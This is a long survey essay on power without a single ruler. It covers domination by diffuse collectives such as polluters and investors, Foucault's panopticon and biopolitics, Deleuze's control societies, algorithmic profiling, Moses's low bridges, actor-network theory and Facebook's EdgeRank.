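The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis has raised a related difficulty. Domination requires arbitrary power, and it is hard to see how employers' conduct can be arbitrary if competition forces it on them. Jaarte thinks this confuses arbitrariness with whim. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it cannot control it, and workers have no more control over an employer who has to cut wages than over one who cuts them on a whim. This is a good account of the workers' position, but neorepublicans cannot accept it as it stands. *Up Close and Personal* gives the example of someone whom a kidnapper forces at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The prisoner is subject to the kidnapper's will, not the guard's. If the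 market left employers as little choice as the guard has, neorepublicans would have to say that nobody dominated the workers, because nobody would be in the kidnapper's position. They can avoid this conclusion only because real employers have more choice than the guard.

### Norms that rank people

Pettit says that a mugger dominates his victim, but the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke thinks this depends on the rank their society gave each of them before they met. The encyclopedia illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he could beat the old man to death, but local law and custom treat him as property and would protect the slaveholder. Gädeke calls this an "opportunistic capacity to interfere", and on her view he remains the dominated party.

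If domination is a matter of rank, it does not need a particular dominator. A woman may avoid every relationship that would put a man in a position to control her and still live among people who give her less of a say in who she is and what she must do. In Gädeke's view, patriarchy dominates this woman. Gädeke also accepts that individuals can dominate when patriarchal norms back them, whereas Rafeeq Hasan denies that individuals as such ever dominate.

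Ordinary acts sustain gender norms. The political theorist Sharon Krause recalls her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. It would be strange to call her mother the dominator, since she has presumably had to walk that way herself. Neorepublicans answer with the facilitation view, which holds that norms only help people to dominate. This explains a nineteenth-century husband's power over his wife. But the norms give no particular person power over a woman who has avoided every such man, although people who follow the norms may still pass her over for a job or discount what she says.

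Andreas Schmidt's example of two gunslingers shows what the two sides disagree about. The gunslingers live in a lawless place and are equally skilled, so either could kill the other at any moment. Each dominates the other if domination is an uncontrolled ability to interfere, but neither does if domination is unequal standing. People have reason to complain about living in fear and about being treated as inferior, and it is not obvious that one word has to cover both complaints. Gädeke and Hasan have a strong case that the complaint about inferior treatment can remain after every individual master is gone, but a weaker case that the complaint about fear can.

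### Two factories and a fisherman

Jaarte's claim does not depend on a market that compels people or a norm that ranks them. In the River case, Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks, and Bart fishes downstream. Waste from either plant alone is harmless, but waste from both combines into a compound that poisons fish.

| | Andy dumps | Andy does not dump |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dumps** | The fish die | The fish live |
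| **Alice does not dump** | The fish live | The fish live |

Alice and Andy, without consulting each other, each tell Bart that they will stop dumping only if he pays the 1,000 dollars a month it costs to dispose of the waste. Bart cannot afford to lose his income and has no legal remedy. He needs only one of them to stop, so he pays one.

Alice cannot force Bart to pay her, because he could pay Andy instead, and Andy is in the same position. Alice and Andy have no common plan and may not know that the other exists, so they are neither a group agent nor a team. On the neorepublican account, nobody dominates Bart. If Alice and Andy form a company that makes the same demand, Bart has the same options and faces the same bill, but the neorepublican must say that he is now dominated. Jaarte finds it hard to see why forming a company should matter to Bart, and concludes that Alice and Andy were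 already dominating him as a diffuse collective.

In general, according to Jaarte, the members of an identifiable diffuse collective dominate B if and only if they share a *behavioural propensity* that constitutes uncontrolled interference with B's basic liberties. The terms need some explanation:

- People share a propensity if it would be rational for each of them, given what they want and believe, to respond to the same trigger in the same way. Here the trigger is not being paid and the response is dumping.
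- The collective is identifiable if its members' behaviour falls under a publicly familiar description, such as "pollution". This leaves out the customers who keep the plants in business.
- The propensity constitutes interference if its combined effect changes what B can rationally do. No member needs to intend this.
- The interference is uncontrolled if B cannot make enough of the members take B's interests into account. The power must also be lopsided.

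Jaarte avoids the coalition problem by counting only what people are disposed to do. Your neighbours could block your front door tomorrow, but they have no tendency to do so. The requirement that power be lopsided rules out ordinary interdependence. Losing voters have to live with the winners' choice, but each loser has the same kind of power over each winner.

So the definition avoids the problem, but it also implies that kind people who have not organised dominate nobody, whereas neorepublicans set out to explain why a kind master is still a master. If Alice and Andy were both generous this year, Bart would not suffer domination, although nothing would protect him if they changed their minds. Jaarte accepts this, because without the shared behaviour nothing unites Alice and Andy even as a diffuse collective. But Jaarte also says that River is wrong for the same reason as ordinary domination,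 because Bart lives at the mercy of people he cannot hold to account. That would still be true if both neighbours were generous.

Another objection is that individual agents still hold all the power in River. Given what Andy does, Alice's decision is worth 1,000 dollars a month to Bart, because he could stop paying if she stopped dumping of her own accord. The same goes for Andy. A neorepublican could say that Bart has two ordinary dominators, each of whom has power over him as long as the other behaves as expected. Pettit's latest account would also require Alice and Andy to know this, and they may not. Still, with only two polluters, the agent-centred description is hard to rule out.

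### When investors leave

This objection is much weaker when hundreds of people are involved and no single one of them matters, as in Jaarte's main example, Capital Flight. A new government with majority support promises to nationalise industries, raise corporate taxes and strengthen unions. Hundreds of investors signal, without coordinating, that they will move their money to a neighbouring country. The government gives up its programme because the resulting recession would harm most citizens and probably cost it the next election. Jaarte cites François Mitterrand's government in France, which took office in 1981 and reversed many of its economic policies after investors moved their capital.

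The investors satisfy the definition. It is rational for each of them to move assets when profits are at risk, and together these moves take away a choice that voters would otherwise have. Most citizens cannot make a similar threat, because workers have to move house to move their labour, and the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of the country's stock-market wealth.

The most serious objection is that the investors might make no difference. If taxes rise in one country only, foreign competitors can invest more, sell better products at lower prices and drive the country's firms out of business. This would cause a recession and force the government to give way even if every investor kept their money in the country out of patriotism. Jaarte answers that real markets are seldom so competitive, and that investors can move money within days, while firms take much longer to lose their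 customers. This difference matters a good deal to a government that has to win an election. Jaarte adds that even if both recessions came at the same moment, the investors would still have exercised power, just as a murderer is still a murderer if someone else would have killed the victim a second later. That is less convincing as an account of citizens' standing, since people who lost their jobs would struggle to tell which kind of recession they were in.

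*Up Close and Personal* questions whether we need extra dominators at all. It replies to the political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who argues that a Roman slave had many masters, because citizens in general upheld the law of slavery and stood ready to catch runaways. He holds that every worker is likewise subject to all the owners whose control of property forces people to find some employer. The paper asks why he stops at the owners, when think-tank writers and even many workers defend the same property laws. It proposes opposing such structures because they drive people into the power of particular bosses. That is a good reason to care about labour law, but it does not cover everything in Capital Flight, where a retired citizen without a boss can also complain that investors overrode the vote.

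### Getting your way without acting

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends a different kind of structural power. He sets aside whether structures themselves have power and argues that agents can have power without doing anything. He calls the power to get what you want without relying on your intentional actions *elicitory power*. It is structural when you have it because of your position in society.

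Dowding could attribute the mafia boss's success to resources the boss never needs to use, so Abizadeh describes versions of the case in which the boss lacks such resources but still gets what he wants. In one version, the boss is a figurehead who cannot punish anybody, and his men know it. They still act on what they think he wants, because they need some way to coordinate and rival gangs would destroy them if he fell. In another, he is old, bedridden and unable to retaliate, but his men can no longer imagine any life other than serving him.

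Abizadeh distinguishes power from luck by asking what would happen if the person wanted something else. A reliable water system gives me the clean water I want, but it would still deliver water if I came to prefer kombucha. I benefit from the system without having power over what it delivers. In Gary, if the politicians kept quiet about the smoke to protect jobs, they would presumably have spoken up had US Steel wanted cleaner air. So the company had power by Abizadeh's test, whereas Dowding would have called it systematically lucky.

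Abizadeh also rejects the idea, which he traces to Dahl, that you exercise power only if things would have gone differently without you. In one example, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk, though any two could have done it. If one had stayed at home, the victim would still have died, so this test gives each assassin a score of zero and implies that nobody killed the victim. Abizadeh replies that each assassin's push was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, which makes him a partial cause. By the same reasoning, each investor in Capital Flight would have a small share of the power, even if the government would never have noticed one investor leaving.

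Abizadeh's most controversial case is a small business owner who cannot leave the country because of family responsibilities. Hundreds of similar owners can leave, so the government keeps corporate taxes low. The immobile owner's wishes have no influence on the government, but Abizadeh says the owner has power over the tax rate because it varies with what he wants. If profits came to depend on skilled workers, all the small owners, including him, would prefer higher taxes to pay for schools, and taxes would rise. This stretches the test too far, because the tax rate would stay the same if the immobile owner alone changed his mind. The rate follows his wishes only while they match those of his class, so "systematically lucky" seems a better description of him. Abizadeh suspects that such a person is not a proper target of resentment.

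### From single users to whole populations

*Automated influence* is the use of automated systems to collect data about people and then change their behaviour, for example with targeted advertisements or recommended posts. A structural critic does better to start from the whole population than from individual users. Critics often say that automated influence wrongs each user by invading their privacy, exploiting them or manipulating them, but these complaints can be weak when applied to one user at a time.

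Suppose a company can train a model on data from one user in five, and can then infer sensitive facts about everyone else from details that nobody can avoid revealing online. If enough other people share their data, withholding yours does almost nothing to protect your privacy. Your only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which is unreasonable for most people, so your consent does little to justify what the company does. Yet none of the people who shared their data obviously wronged you.

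The charge of exploitation changes similarly. One person's data is worth next to nothing, so free use of a search engine may be a fair exchange for it, but everybody's data together is worth a great deal, and the company that has assembled it decides alone what to learn from it and who may know the results. Manipulation, too, can matter far more to an electorate than to any one voter. Even a nudge that fails can do damage, because citizens who believe others are being manipulated have less reason to argue with them in good faith.

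Structural theorists are right that these situations arise from millions of separate choices, which produce a result nobody voted for. Unlike the choices in a housing market, these leave a few companies in control. Lukes could name those companies, and Hayward could describe the pattern of choices behind their position. Limiting what they do would require an authority with a great deal of power to set common rules for every platform. Users would exchange one unaccountable power for another if the companies wrote the rules themselves or a government took over their access to everyone's data.

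## Foucault and his successors on power without a ruler

Hayward's picture of power as a network of boundaries owes much to the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984). Foucault thought political theorists still modelled power on a king who lays down laws for others to obey, so they kept looking for whoever was at the top. He studied prisons, clinics and families instead, and found a good deal of control there that no ruler had ordered. His account changed during the 1970s, and later writers on computing have taken up different parts of it.

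### Aims without an author

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault treats power as something people exercise in many unequal relations, such as those between doctor and patient or parent and child. Nobody owns it, and states, laws and ruling groups are only the "terminal forms" it takes. His central claim is that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because every exercise of power has an aim, which people often state openly. They are nonsubjective because these local tactics spread and support one another until they form a large strategy that nobody devised, though its logic is clear. Foucault tells his readers not to look for a headquarters, because neither the governing class nor the people who make the biggest economic decisions direct the whole network.

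One of Foucault's cases is the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot. Families in nineteenth-century France brought Charcot their troubled relatives for treatment. He separated the patients from their families so that he could observe them undisturbed, and tried to return them fit for family life. In Foucault's account, these dealings helped give medicine authority over people's sexual lives, though neither the families nor Charcot needed to intend this.

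Foucault also insists that power produces things as well as forbidding them. When psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder, they made stronger social controls possible, but they also gave the people they classified a vocabulary that those people used to argue that their desires were natural.

A historian could refute a particular account of this kind by finding a planner, or by showing that the local tactics never supported one another and so formed no strategy. The Federal Housing Administration's rules, for example, show that much of the racial pattern in American suburbs once had something like a central planner.

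### A tower that anyone can run

The best-known example in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The cells form a ring around a tower. Each cell has a window on the outer wall and another facing the tower, so an inspector in the tower can see the prisoner's outline against the light. Blinds and partitions hide the inspector. The prisoner knows he may be watched but never knows when, so he polices his own behaviour as if he were always being watched.

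Who sits in the Panopticon's tower hardly matters. Bentham thought the director's family, friends or servants could stand in for him, and Foucault adds that their motives are irrelevant, since a malicious child would do as well as a curious philosopher. He concludes that the Panopticon "automatizes and disindividualizes power". The layout of the building replaces the ruler's person and ceremonies as the source of power.

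This is weaker evidence of a missing centre than it seems. The prisoner's obedience does not depend on who the inspector is, but somebody commissioned the building, and somebody decides who goes into it and could order the blinds taken down. Only the first of the four meanings of "no human centre" clearly applies, because nobody has to decide individual cases.

The mechanism also depends on what prisoners believe. The account would fail if prisoners who believed in the inspector behaved no differently from those who did not, and we cannot tell from Bentham's drawings whether they would. Gehring, in *The Inverted Eye. Panopticon and Panopticism, Revisited*, argues that many readers have misread the chapter, which presents the panopticon as the diagram of a mechanism "reduced to its ideal form".

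### Governing by the curve

In January 1978, in the lectures that became *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault called the panopticon "archaic" because it still puts someone in the centre who sees everything. He had become interested in a kind of government that acts on a population without watching each member of it, and used smallpox as his example.

In the eighteenth century, a newborn child had a two in three chance of catching smallpox, and statisticians put the death rate at 1 in 7.782. The older response to epidemics was to treat the sick and keep them away from the healthy. From about 1720, European doctors could also inoculate people, giving them a mild case to protect them from a severe one. Medical theory could not explain why this worked, and inoculation killed some people, so its supporters relied on figures. They counted cases and calculated the risk for each age group,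 place and occupation. The risk was especially high for children under three, and higher in towns than in the countryside. The aim was to bring the highest rates down towards the general rate, which would also lower the general rate.

Foucault contrasts this with discipline. A drill sergeant starts from the correct way to load a rifle, trains recruits to do it, and separates those who can from those who cannot. With smallpox, the norm comes only after measurement, when the rates of the more fortunate groups become the norm for the rest. This kind of government works by changing people's circumstances, and therefore their odds, so it doesn't rely mainly on obedience. The feed in the election example worked the same way.

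In Foucault's account, somebody still has to decide which odds to change. The editors of the lectures cite a 1760 essay by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who calculated that inoculation would gain society several thousand people. Even if it killed infants, he thought this preferable to losing adults who had become useful. He concluded that inoculation would always be in the interest of princes, provided one ignored the individual's point of view. The mathematician D'Alembert attacked the essay. Foucault refers in this lecture to "those who govern", so his account still includes a government, although the sovereign's eye is no longer at the centre.

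Foucault's account depends on these figures having changed what governments did. If officials had collected them and gone on isolating the sick exactly as before, he would have been describing only a change in record-keeping.

### Passwords instead of walls

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze thought that the institutions of discipline were giving way to a newer form of power, which he called control and believed Foucault had seen coming. His essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) describes the school, the factory and the prison as moulds that people enter one after another, each giving them a fixed shape. Control is a *modulation*, like a mould that keeps changing while the person is inside it. A factory set wages for its workers collectively, whereas a corporation adjusts each salary according to merit and sets employees against one another. Pupils used to finish school with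 an examination, but adults now remain in perpetual training. Deleuze also counts medicine that singles out people at risk as part of control, which makes the smallpox tables closer to control than to discipline.

Disciplinary institutions identified people by a signature and gave each a number to mark their place in the mass. Deleuze thinks that control works by passwords, which grant or deny access. Each decision requires only the relevant pieces of data about a person, so he says that individuals have become "dividuals". He borrows the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari's example of an imagined city where an electronic card lets you leave your flat, your street and your neighbourhood, but might not work on some days or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everyone is. Cameron Shackell, of the Queensland University of Technology, finds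 the same logic in the smartphone, which guides its owner more by suggestion than by refusal.

Control, like inoculation, does not require people to absorb any rules. An access card can stop someone who has never wondered why it might fail, whereas the panopticon works only on a prisoner who thinks about the tower. Deleuze adds that the conditions of access can change for one person from hour to hour. He also writes that marketing has become the instrument of social control and has produced a new breed of masters, so he does not claim that nobody is in charge.

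The essay has done badly as a forecast in one respect. Deleuze wrote that everyone knew the prison, the school and the factory were finished, and all three still exist, but he left open how long they would take to expire. Guattari's card is a fairer test of the essay. If cards mostly failed because of fixed rules that their holders could look up in advance, the city would have ordinary locks with a timetable, and the term "modulation" would add nothing to the description.

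### Governing through profiles

Foucault used *governmentality* for the techniques and ways of thinking by which people govern the conduct of others. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, extend it to computing. They define algorithmic governmentality as a way of governing based on the automated collection and analysis of large amounts of data to model, anticipate and affect people's behaviour in advance. They divide it into three stages, which merge in practice.

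Suppose a woman uses a video app with a recommendation feed. In the first stage, the app records that she watched a clip about back pain to the end at eleven at night and skipped a news clip after two seconds. It stores such details by default, before anyone knows what they will be used for. Each one is trivial, so people hardly mind leaving it behind. Rouvroy and Berns think her consent is weak here, although nobody has stolen anything from her.

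In the second stage, a program compares her records with millions of others. It finds that people who finish clips about back pain late at night often finish clips about insomnia too, a link no researcher had suggested. The program estimates that, if the app shows her both, she has a 30 per cent chance of finishing an insomnia clip and a 12 per cent chance of finishing another news clip.

The third stage is action. The app puts the insomnia clip at the top of her feed before she has searched for anything. If she would otherwise have had only a 2 per cent chance of coming across the clip and finishing it, then in Dahl's notation

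*M* = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28

The program changes what she sees without anyone giving her an order, which is what Rouvroy and Berns mean by acting on a person's environment. If she finishes the clip, the program has one more case supporting the correlation, and if she skips it, the next estimate will be lower. They argue that "misfire" loses its meaning because every error can be used to improve the profile. In screening for fraud or terrorism, a false alarm may not even count as an error, since the aim is to miss no real case.

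No one has asked the woman what she wants. The app works from what Rouvroy and Berns call her *statistical double*, a set of correlations that she has never seen. They contrast this with law, whose requirements are public, so people can argue with them or break them and take the punishment. A ranking that changes after every click contains no fixed rule for her to disobey. She also cannot do what the people classified by nineteenth-century psychiatrists did, because the late-night viewers in her group have no common name and do not know they are a group.

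Rouvroy and Berns say that such systems do not arise independently of human intentions. Somebody chose to record viewing time, to predict whether she would finish a clip, and to rank clips by that prediction. The company could instead have tried to predict whether she would be glad the next morning that she had watched it. Nobody picked the insomnia clip for her, and perhaps nobody intended to keep tired people awake, but the company can change the prediction target for every user at once.

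Their everyday example is weaker. A traveller sees a fare of €180 from Brussels to Pisa, looks elsewhere for half an hour and returns to find it €50 more expensive. The fare is still €180 on another computer. They say this is because the site has marked the traveller as "captive". But they name no airline and report no systematic test, and fares can also rise because seats have sold. Researchers could check this by requesting the same fare at the same moment from many computers, some with a browsing history and some without.

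The wider theory would be harder to defend if people regularly looked up their profiles, disputed them and got them changed, because the systems would then be dealing with persons. It would also be harder to defend if averages by age and sex predicted behaviour as well as the profiles do, since Rouvroy and Berns hold that these systems no longer rely on averages.

### The form before the algorithm

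Rouvroy and Berns begin with data that people leave behind without thinking. The American philosopher Colin Koopman starts earlier, with the forms that determine what can become data. In *Inhuman Hermeneutics of the Self*, Gamez (2023) describes Koopman's book *How We Became Our Data* in detail but disagrees with its main conclusion.

Koopman tells three American histories, largely from the years between the world wars. Officials standardised birth registration, which gave each person a file that others could add to. Psychologists broke personality down into measurable traits. The property business began to record race in its data, which made possible "redlining", the marking of certain neighbourhoods as bad credit risks. Koopman argues that these formats "fasten" people in two senses, by tying them to an identity and by speeding their passage through offices and institutions. He calls this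 *infopower*.

This adds another place to look for power, one that critics of algorithms easily miss. An algorithm can use only the information that somebody has created a field to record. The video app's engineers created a field for seconds watched but none for regret, which limits what any later program can learn about the woman.

Koopman also disagrees with Rouvroy and Berns about how closely data belong to a person. They worry that the statistical double is too detached from us, while he denies that the "data self" is merely a double. Both can be right, because they have different records in mind. A birth certificate follows someone for life, and officials may refuse to act without it, so it is more than a representation of that person. A profile that changes every evening is less closely tied to anyone.

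One could test whether formats matter as much as Koopman thinks by comparing towns that used different property forms but were otherwise alike. If lenders discriminated just as much where the form had no entry for race, the form contributed little to the discrimination.

Gamez objects that infopower is not a new kind of power, because all social life offers people ready-made categories. Email changed how people communicate and how they relate to authority, but that does not call for a theory of "mailpower". Gamez would recognise a new kind of power only where a new way of knowing and a new kind of self come with it, and warns of an "explosion of powers", since theorists have already proposed datapower, metric power, psycho-power and many others. This is a good reason to be cautious about naming new kinds of power. It does not undermine Koopman's histories, because a form's effects on Black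 homebuyers do not depend on whether form-filling deserves its own name.

### Has prediction replaced discipline?

Deleuze thought control was replacing discipline. *From Disciplinary Societies to Algorithmic Control* (2025) makes the same claim about present-day systems, which act on people before they have done anything and offer no single place to protest. The article compares theories and contains no new measurements. Gamez similarly observes that the panopticon made people careful, but that people now disclose intimate and even compromising things online with surprisingly little concern. He admits that this is anecdotal.

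Koopman thinks newer forms of power are layered on older ones, rather than one epoch succeeding another. Gamez agrees, and regards the age of big data as an intensification of *biopolitics*, Foucault's term for governing the life of populations.

The evidence from gig work favours layering. Rieder (2017), in *Beyond Surveillance*, describes Uber as a company that uses software to organise a market, matching drivers with riders and handling prices, contracts and payments. Uber also relies on riders' ratings of drivers, and publishes tips for drivers on keeping their ratings high. Rieder says that this is where markets and disciplines intersect. Drivers who worry about their ratings are in much the same position as Bentham's prisoners, since they know the standard and know that any passenger might mark them down. Their constantly changing pay is modulation in Deleuze's sense. People who post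 online for a living are in a similar position, but the media scholar Taina Bucher has argued that they have to fear disappearing from view instead.

Discipline depends on people knowing about the watching, but prediction can work on people who have never heard of it, and may even work better on them. A platform could soon find out which mechanism it was relying on by telling some drivers about a score and concealing it from others.

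Foucault never quite chose between them. Villadsen (2024), in *‘The Subject and Power’*, finds two accounts in Foucault's 1982 essay of the same name. In the first half, the modern state governs people both as a statistical mass and as individuals whose consciences it guides. In the second half, government only arranges the environment in which people make their choices. Villadsen suggests applying the first half's pairing of mass and individual to predictive profiling. This fits the Uber drivers better than the idea that one form of power has replaced the other.

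### A strategy without a strategist

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objected in the 1980s that a strategy without a strategist needs explaining. He accepted that a social pattern can serve a purpose nobody had in mind. In a market, for example, buyers and sellers look after themselves and produce an order that none of them planned. But we can explain how their purposes lead to that order, and Taylor thought Foucault had left out this kind of explanation.

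Under Foucault's rule of "double conditioning", no large strategy works without local relations to support it, and no local arrangement lasts unless it fits into a larger strategy. This suggests a selection process in which tactics that happen to fit survive and others die out. But he says little about how the selection happens, except that tactics attract and propagate one another. Taylor seems to be right that Foucault describes the missing step without explaining it.

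We can supply that explanation for the video feed. The training procedure keeps whatever improves the program's predictions, and the app promotes the clips with the highest estimates, so it could gather a large audience of tired people without anybody planning it. But this explanation traces the result back to the people who chose the target, a conclusion that theorists of power without a ruler want to avoid.

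Another common complaint is that if power is everywhere, it explains nothing. Saying that a prison and a happy family both contain power relations doesn't tell us why they differ. Foucault answers that power is everywhere because it comes from everywhere, and that the word is only a name for a complicated situation in a particular society. In *The Subject and Power*, he adds that his general theme had always been the subject rather than power, meaning the ways in which human beings are made into, and make themselves into, particular kinds of person. If so, any explanation has to come from particular mechanisms, which differ in ways we can observe. For example, an empty watchtower controls people only if they believe somebody may be in it, while inoculation protects a child even if the child has never heard of statistics.

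The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1981 that Foucault's vocabulary of domination and resistance implies that something is wrong, but that he gives no standard for calling one form of power worse than another. If every society depends on power, it is unclear why people should resist it in their own.

Foucault's defenders can reply that he starts from refusals that people have already made. Gamez quotes Foucault's phrase "decision-making will not to be governed", and Villadsen notes that he approached the subject through actual struggles against psychiatric, medical and educational authorities. However, people also refuse things that are good for them or for others. A parent who refused to have a child inoculated in 1760 might have been resisting Bernoulli's princes, or exposing the neighbours' children to smallpox, or both. Foucault's account describes the refusal well but gives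 us no way to decide whether to support it.

For that we need a standard from elsewhere, such as Hayward's, which is how far people can help to reshape the power relations that affect them. By that standard, the woman with the video app would be better off if she could choose which things about her the app predicts, even if it went on collecting, correlating and ranking as before.

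## Power built into technology and networks

The video app's engineers could change what it predicts with one software update, but a bridge, or a form that thousands of offices use, is much harder to change. Sociologists of technology study how people build their choices into such things. Those choices may affect others long after the people who made them have changed jobs or died.

### The low bridges of Long Island

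In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that physical objects can embody power relations. His best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, scenic roads that Robert Moses began building in the 1920s. Moses directed much of New York's public construction for decades. According to Winner, he made the bridges too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who seldom owned cars, away from the beaches.

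Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found no earlier source for the motive. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, and higher bridges would have cost much more. A railway and ordinary roads also ran to Long Island. Scholars changed the story as they repeated it, and even Winner, in his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road.

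The planning historian Thomas Campanella also doubted the story, though not Moses's bigotry, as he explains in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He then compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Moses's were substantially lower. A general ban on buses cannot explain that difference, so Joerges was probably too quick to dismiss the story. But the bridges' height does not prove a racist motive, and nobody has shown that they changed who went to the beach.

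The bridges would matter even if Moses had no such motive. A later official could lift the ban on buses by signing an order, but would have to rebuild the bridges before buses could use the road. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit one of them decades after Moses left office.

Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more relevant to power without a centre. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by Winner's account some 32,000 jobs had gone by the end of the 1970s. Winner thought this had happened without anyone plotting it, because university research had long favoured large growers and so each new invention was likely to help them again.

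### Giving a door a job

In Winner's bridge story, a person builds a purpose into an object. Actor-network theory is concerned with what the object then contributes. The French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon founded the theory with their British colleague John Law. Law describes society as nothing other than patterned networks of people, machines, animals, texts, money and buildings. *The Actor-Network Theory and the Question of Power* (Mladenović and Prodanović, 2026) presents the theory as a challenge to the traditional division between structure and agency, which Lukes and Hayward had argued over.

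Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explains the idea with a door. A hinged door lets people go in and out of a building without letting in the cold, but visitors forget to close it. The owners could train every visitor, or hire and train one porter, but a porter costs money and may fall asleep. So they fit a spring. It works day and night, but it slams the door, and visitors have to learn to avoid being hit. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently, using energy stored from the visitor's push.

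Latour calls each transfer of work to a device *delegation*, and the behaviour the device then requires of people *prescription*. He suggests measuring what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. The hydraulic closer replaces a porter, but its installer presumably did not consider that it would also keep out Latour's small nephews and his grandmother, who are not strong enough to push the door open.

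A speed bump, which the French call a "policeman lying down", shows how far delegation can go. A road authority can rely on drivers to notice roadworks, put up a sign, or station someone with a red flag. If it builds a bump, even drivers who don't care about the law will slow down to protect their suspension.

People can sometimes override the constraints built into a device. Latour imagines a driver who, annoyed that his car won't start until he fastens his seat belt, has a mechanic disconnect the sensor. Devices also depend on other things to have much effect. A door-closer, for example, is useless unless maps and roads bring visitors to the door. According to Joerges, Winner looks for power in an object's design, while Latour looks for it in the object's connections with people and other objects.

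### How three researchers came to speak for a bay

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, studied how such connections form and break. In the 1970s, scallops were becoming scarce in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Three marine researchers had seen Japanese growers raise larvae on underwater collectors, safe from predators, and wanted to try this at home. Callon follows their attempt through four "moments", which can overlap:

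1. **Problematisation.** The researchers defined everybody's problem in a way that made their own work indispensable. Fishermen wanted a lasting catch, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops had to survive. All of this now seemed to depend on whether the local species would anchor itself to collectors. Callon calls such a question an *obligatory passage point*.
2. **Interessement.** They then separated the others from competing influences. Netted bags kept the larvae away from starfish, currents and dredges. Graphs of the falling stock were meant to draw the fishermen's representatives away from short-term profit.
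3. **Enrolment.** Each party had to accept its role. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion, while fellow scientists wanted credit for earlier work. The larvae gave the most trouble, and the researchers had to experiment with different depths, locations and materials.
4. **Mobilisation.** A few individuals came to stand for everyone else. About a hundred anchored larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, the three researchers spoke for all of them with the help of diagrams and tables.

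Callon calls the whole process *translation*. In this case it failed within a few years. New collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged up the young scallops from the protected area. The researchers' director and funders began to doubt the project. The three researchers still knew at least as much about scallops as before, but they could no longer commit anyone else to their plan.

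Latour (1986) argues in *The power of associations* that someone who merely "has" power has not yet made anything happen, and that when someone exercises power, other people do the acting. He thinks a command travels because each person along the way takes it up for their own reasons, often changing it in the process, and not because of any force its author gave it. Power is therefore the result of people's compliance, so it is circular to explain their compliance by the leader's power.

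Moses's career fits this quite well. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2007) describes how he threatened, badgered and appeased officials and business partners, and trimmed projects to satisfy objectors. He also used press releases and stylish brochures to create an impression of irresistible energy, which suggests that his power depended on what others believed about him.

But officials found it harder to refuse Moses than to refuse an ordinary citizen, partly because he controlled the tolls from the Triborough Bridge. The tolls paid for much of his building and helped him escape the control of elected politicians. Latour can include this money in the network, because he holds that material resources make connections last. Still, the owner of money can save it and use it later, which is much of what people mean by *having* power. Latour is right that commands do not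 enforce themselves, but his argument does not show that power is never a capacity.

### Categories, code and feeds

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star extended this kind of study to paperwork in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). Their harshest case is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned every person to a racial group. The assignment determined where people could live and whom they could marry, and it sometimes put members of one family into different groups. Bowker and Star use *torque* to describe what happens to a person's life when a category does not fit it. They also studied nurses who drew up a standard list of nursing tasks. The list made visible the work that hospitals had never counted, but managers could also use it to monitor the nurses.

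Koopman makes a similar point about forms that recorded race. Bowker and Star add that a category becomes harder to change as more organisations rely on it. If hospitals, insurers and statisticians all use the same code for a disease, a hospital that invents a better code will have trouble getting paid by insurers.

The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig treated software as a form of regulation in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He lists four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture. A smoker, for instance, is constrained by age limits, disapproving friends, the cost of cigarettes and how strongly they smell. Online, code serves as the architecture. A chatbot's refusal of a request is a constraint of this kind.

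Lessig repeats the story of Moses's bridges to warn that governments can regulate through architecture without admitting it, so that people blame the road or the program instead of the government. Someone still holds power in these cases, but is hidden. Unlike the builder of a bridge, a company can alter its chatbot overnight for every user, though it cannot alter the copies of a model that it has released for download.

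The media scholar Taina Bucher examined code that decides who gets seen. Bucher (2012), in *Want to be on the top?*, analysed EdgeRank, the formula that Facebook then used to order posts in its News Feed. For each interaction *e* with a post, such as a comment or a "like", the formula multiplied three numbers and then added up the products:

score = Σ *uₑ* × *wₑ* × *dₑ*

Here *u* is how close the viewer is to the person who interacted, *w* is the type of interaction, and *d* is how recent it is. With made-up values, a close friend's comment from this morning might add 0.9 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.8 points, and an acquaintance's fresh "like" only 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. Posts that attract comments therefore reach more people, who may comment in turn, while few people see other posts.

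Bucher concludes that Facebook reverses Foucault's prison. The prisoner behaves well because someone may be watching, whereas the Facebook user keeps posting and commenting because people who stop may not be seen.

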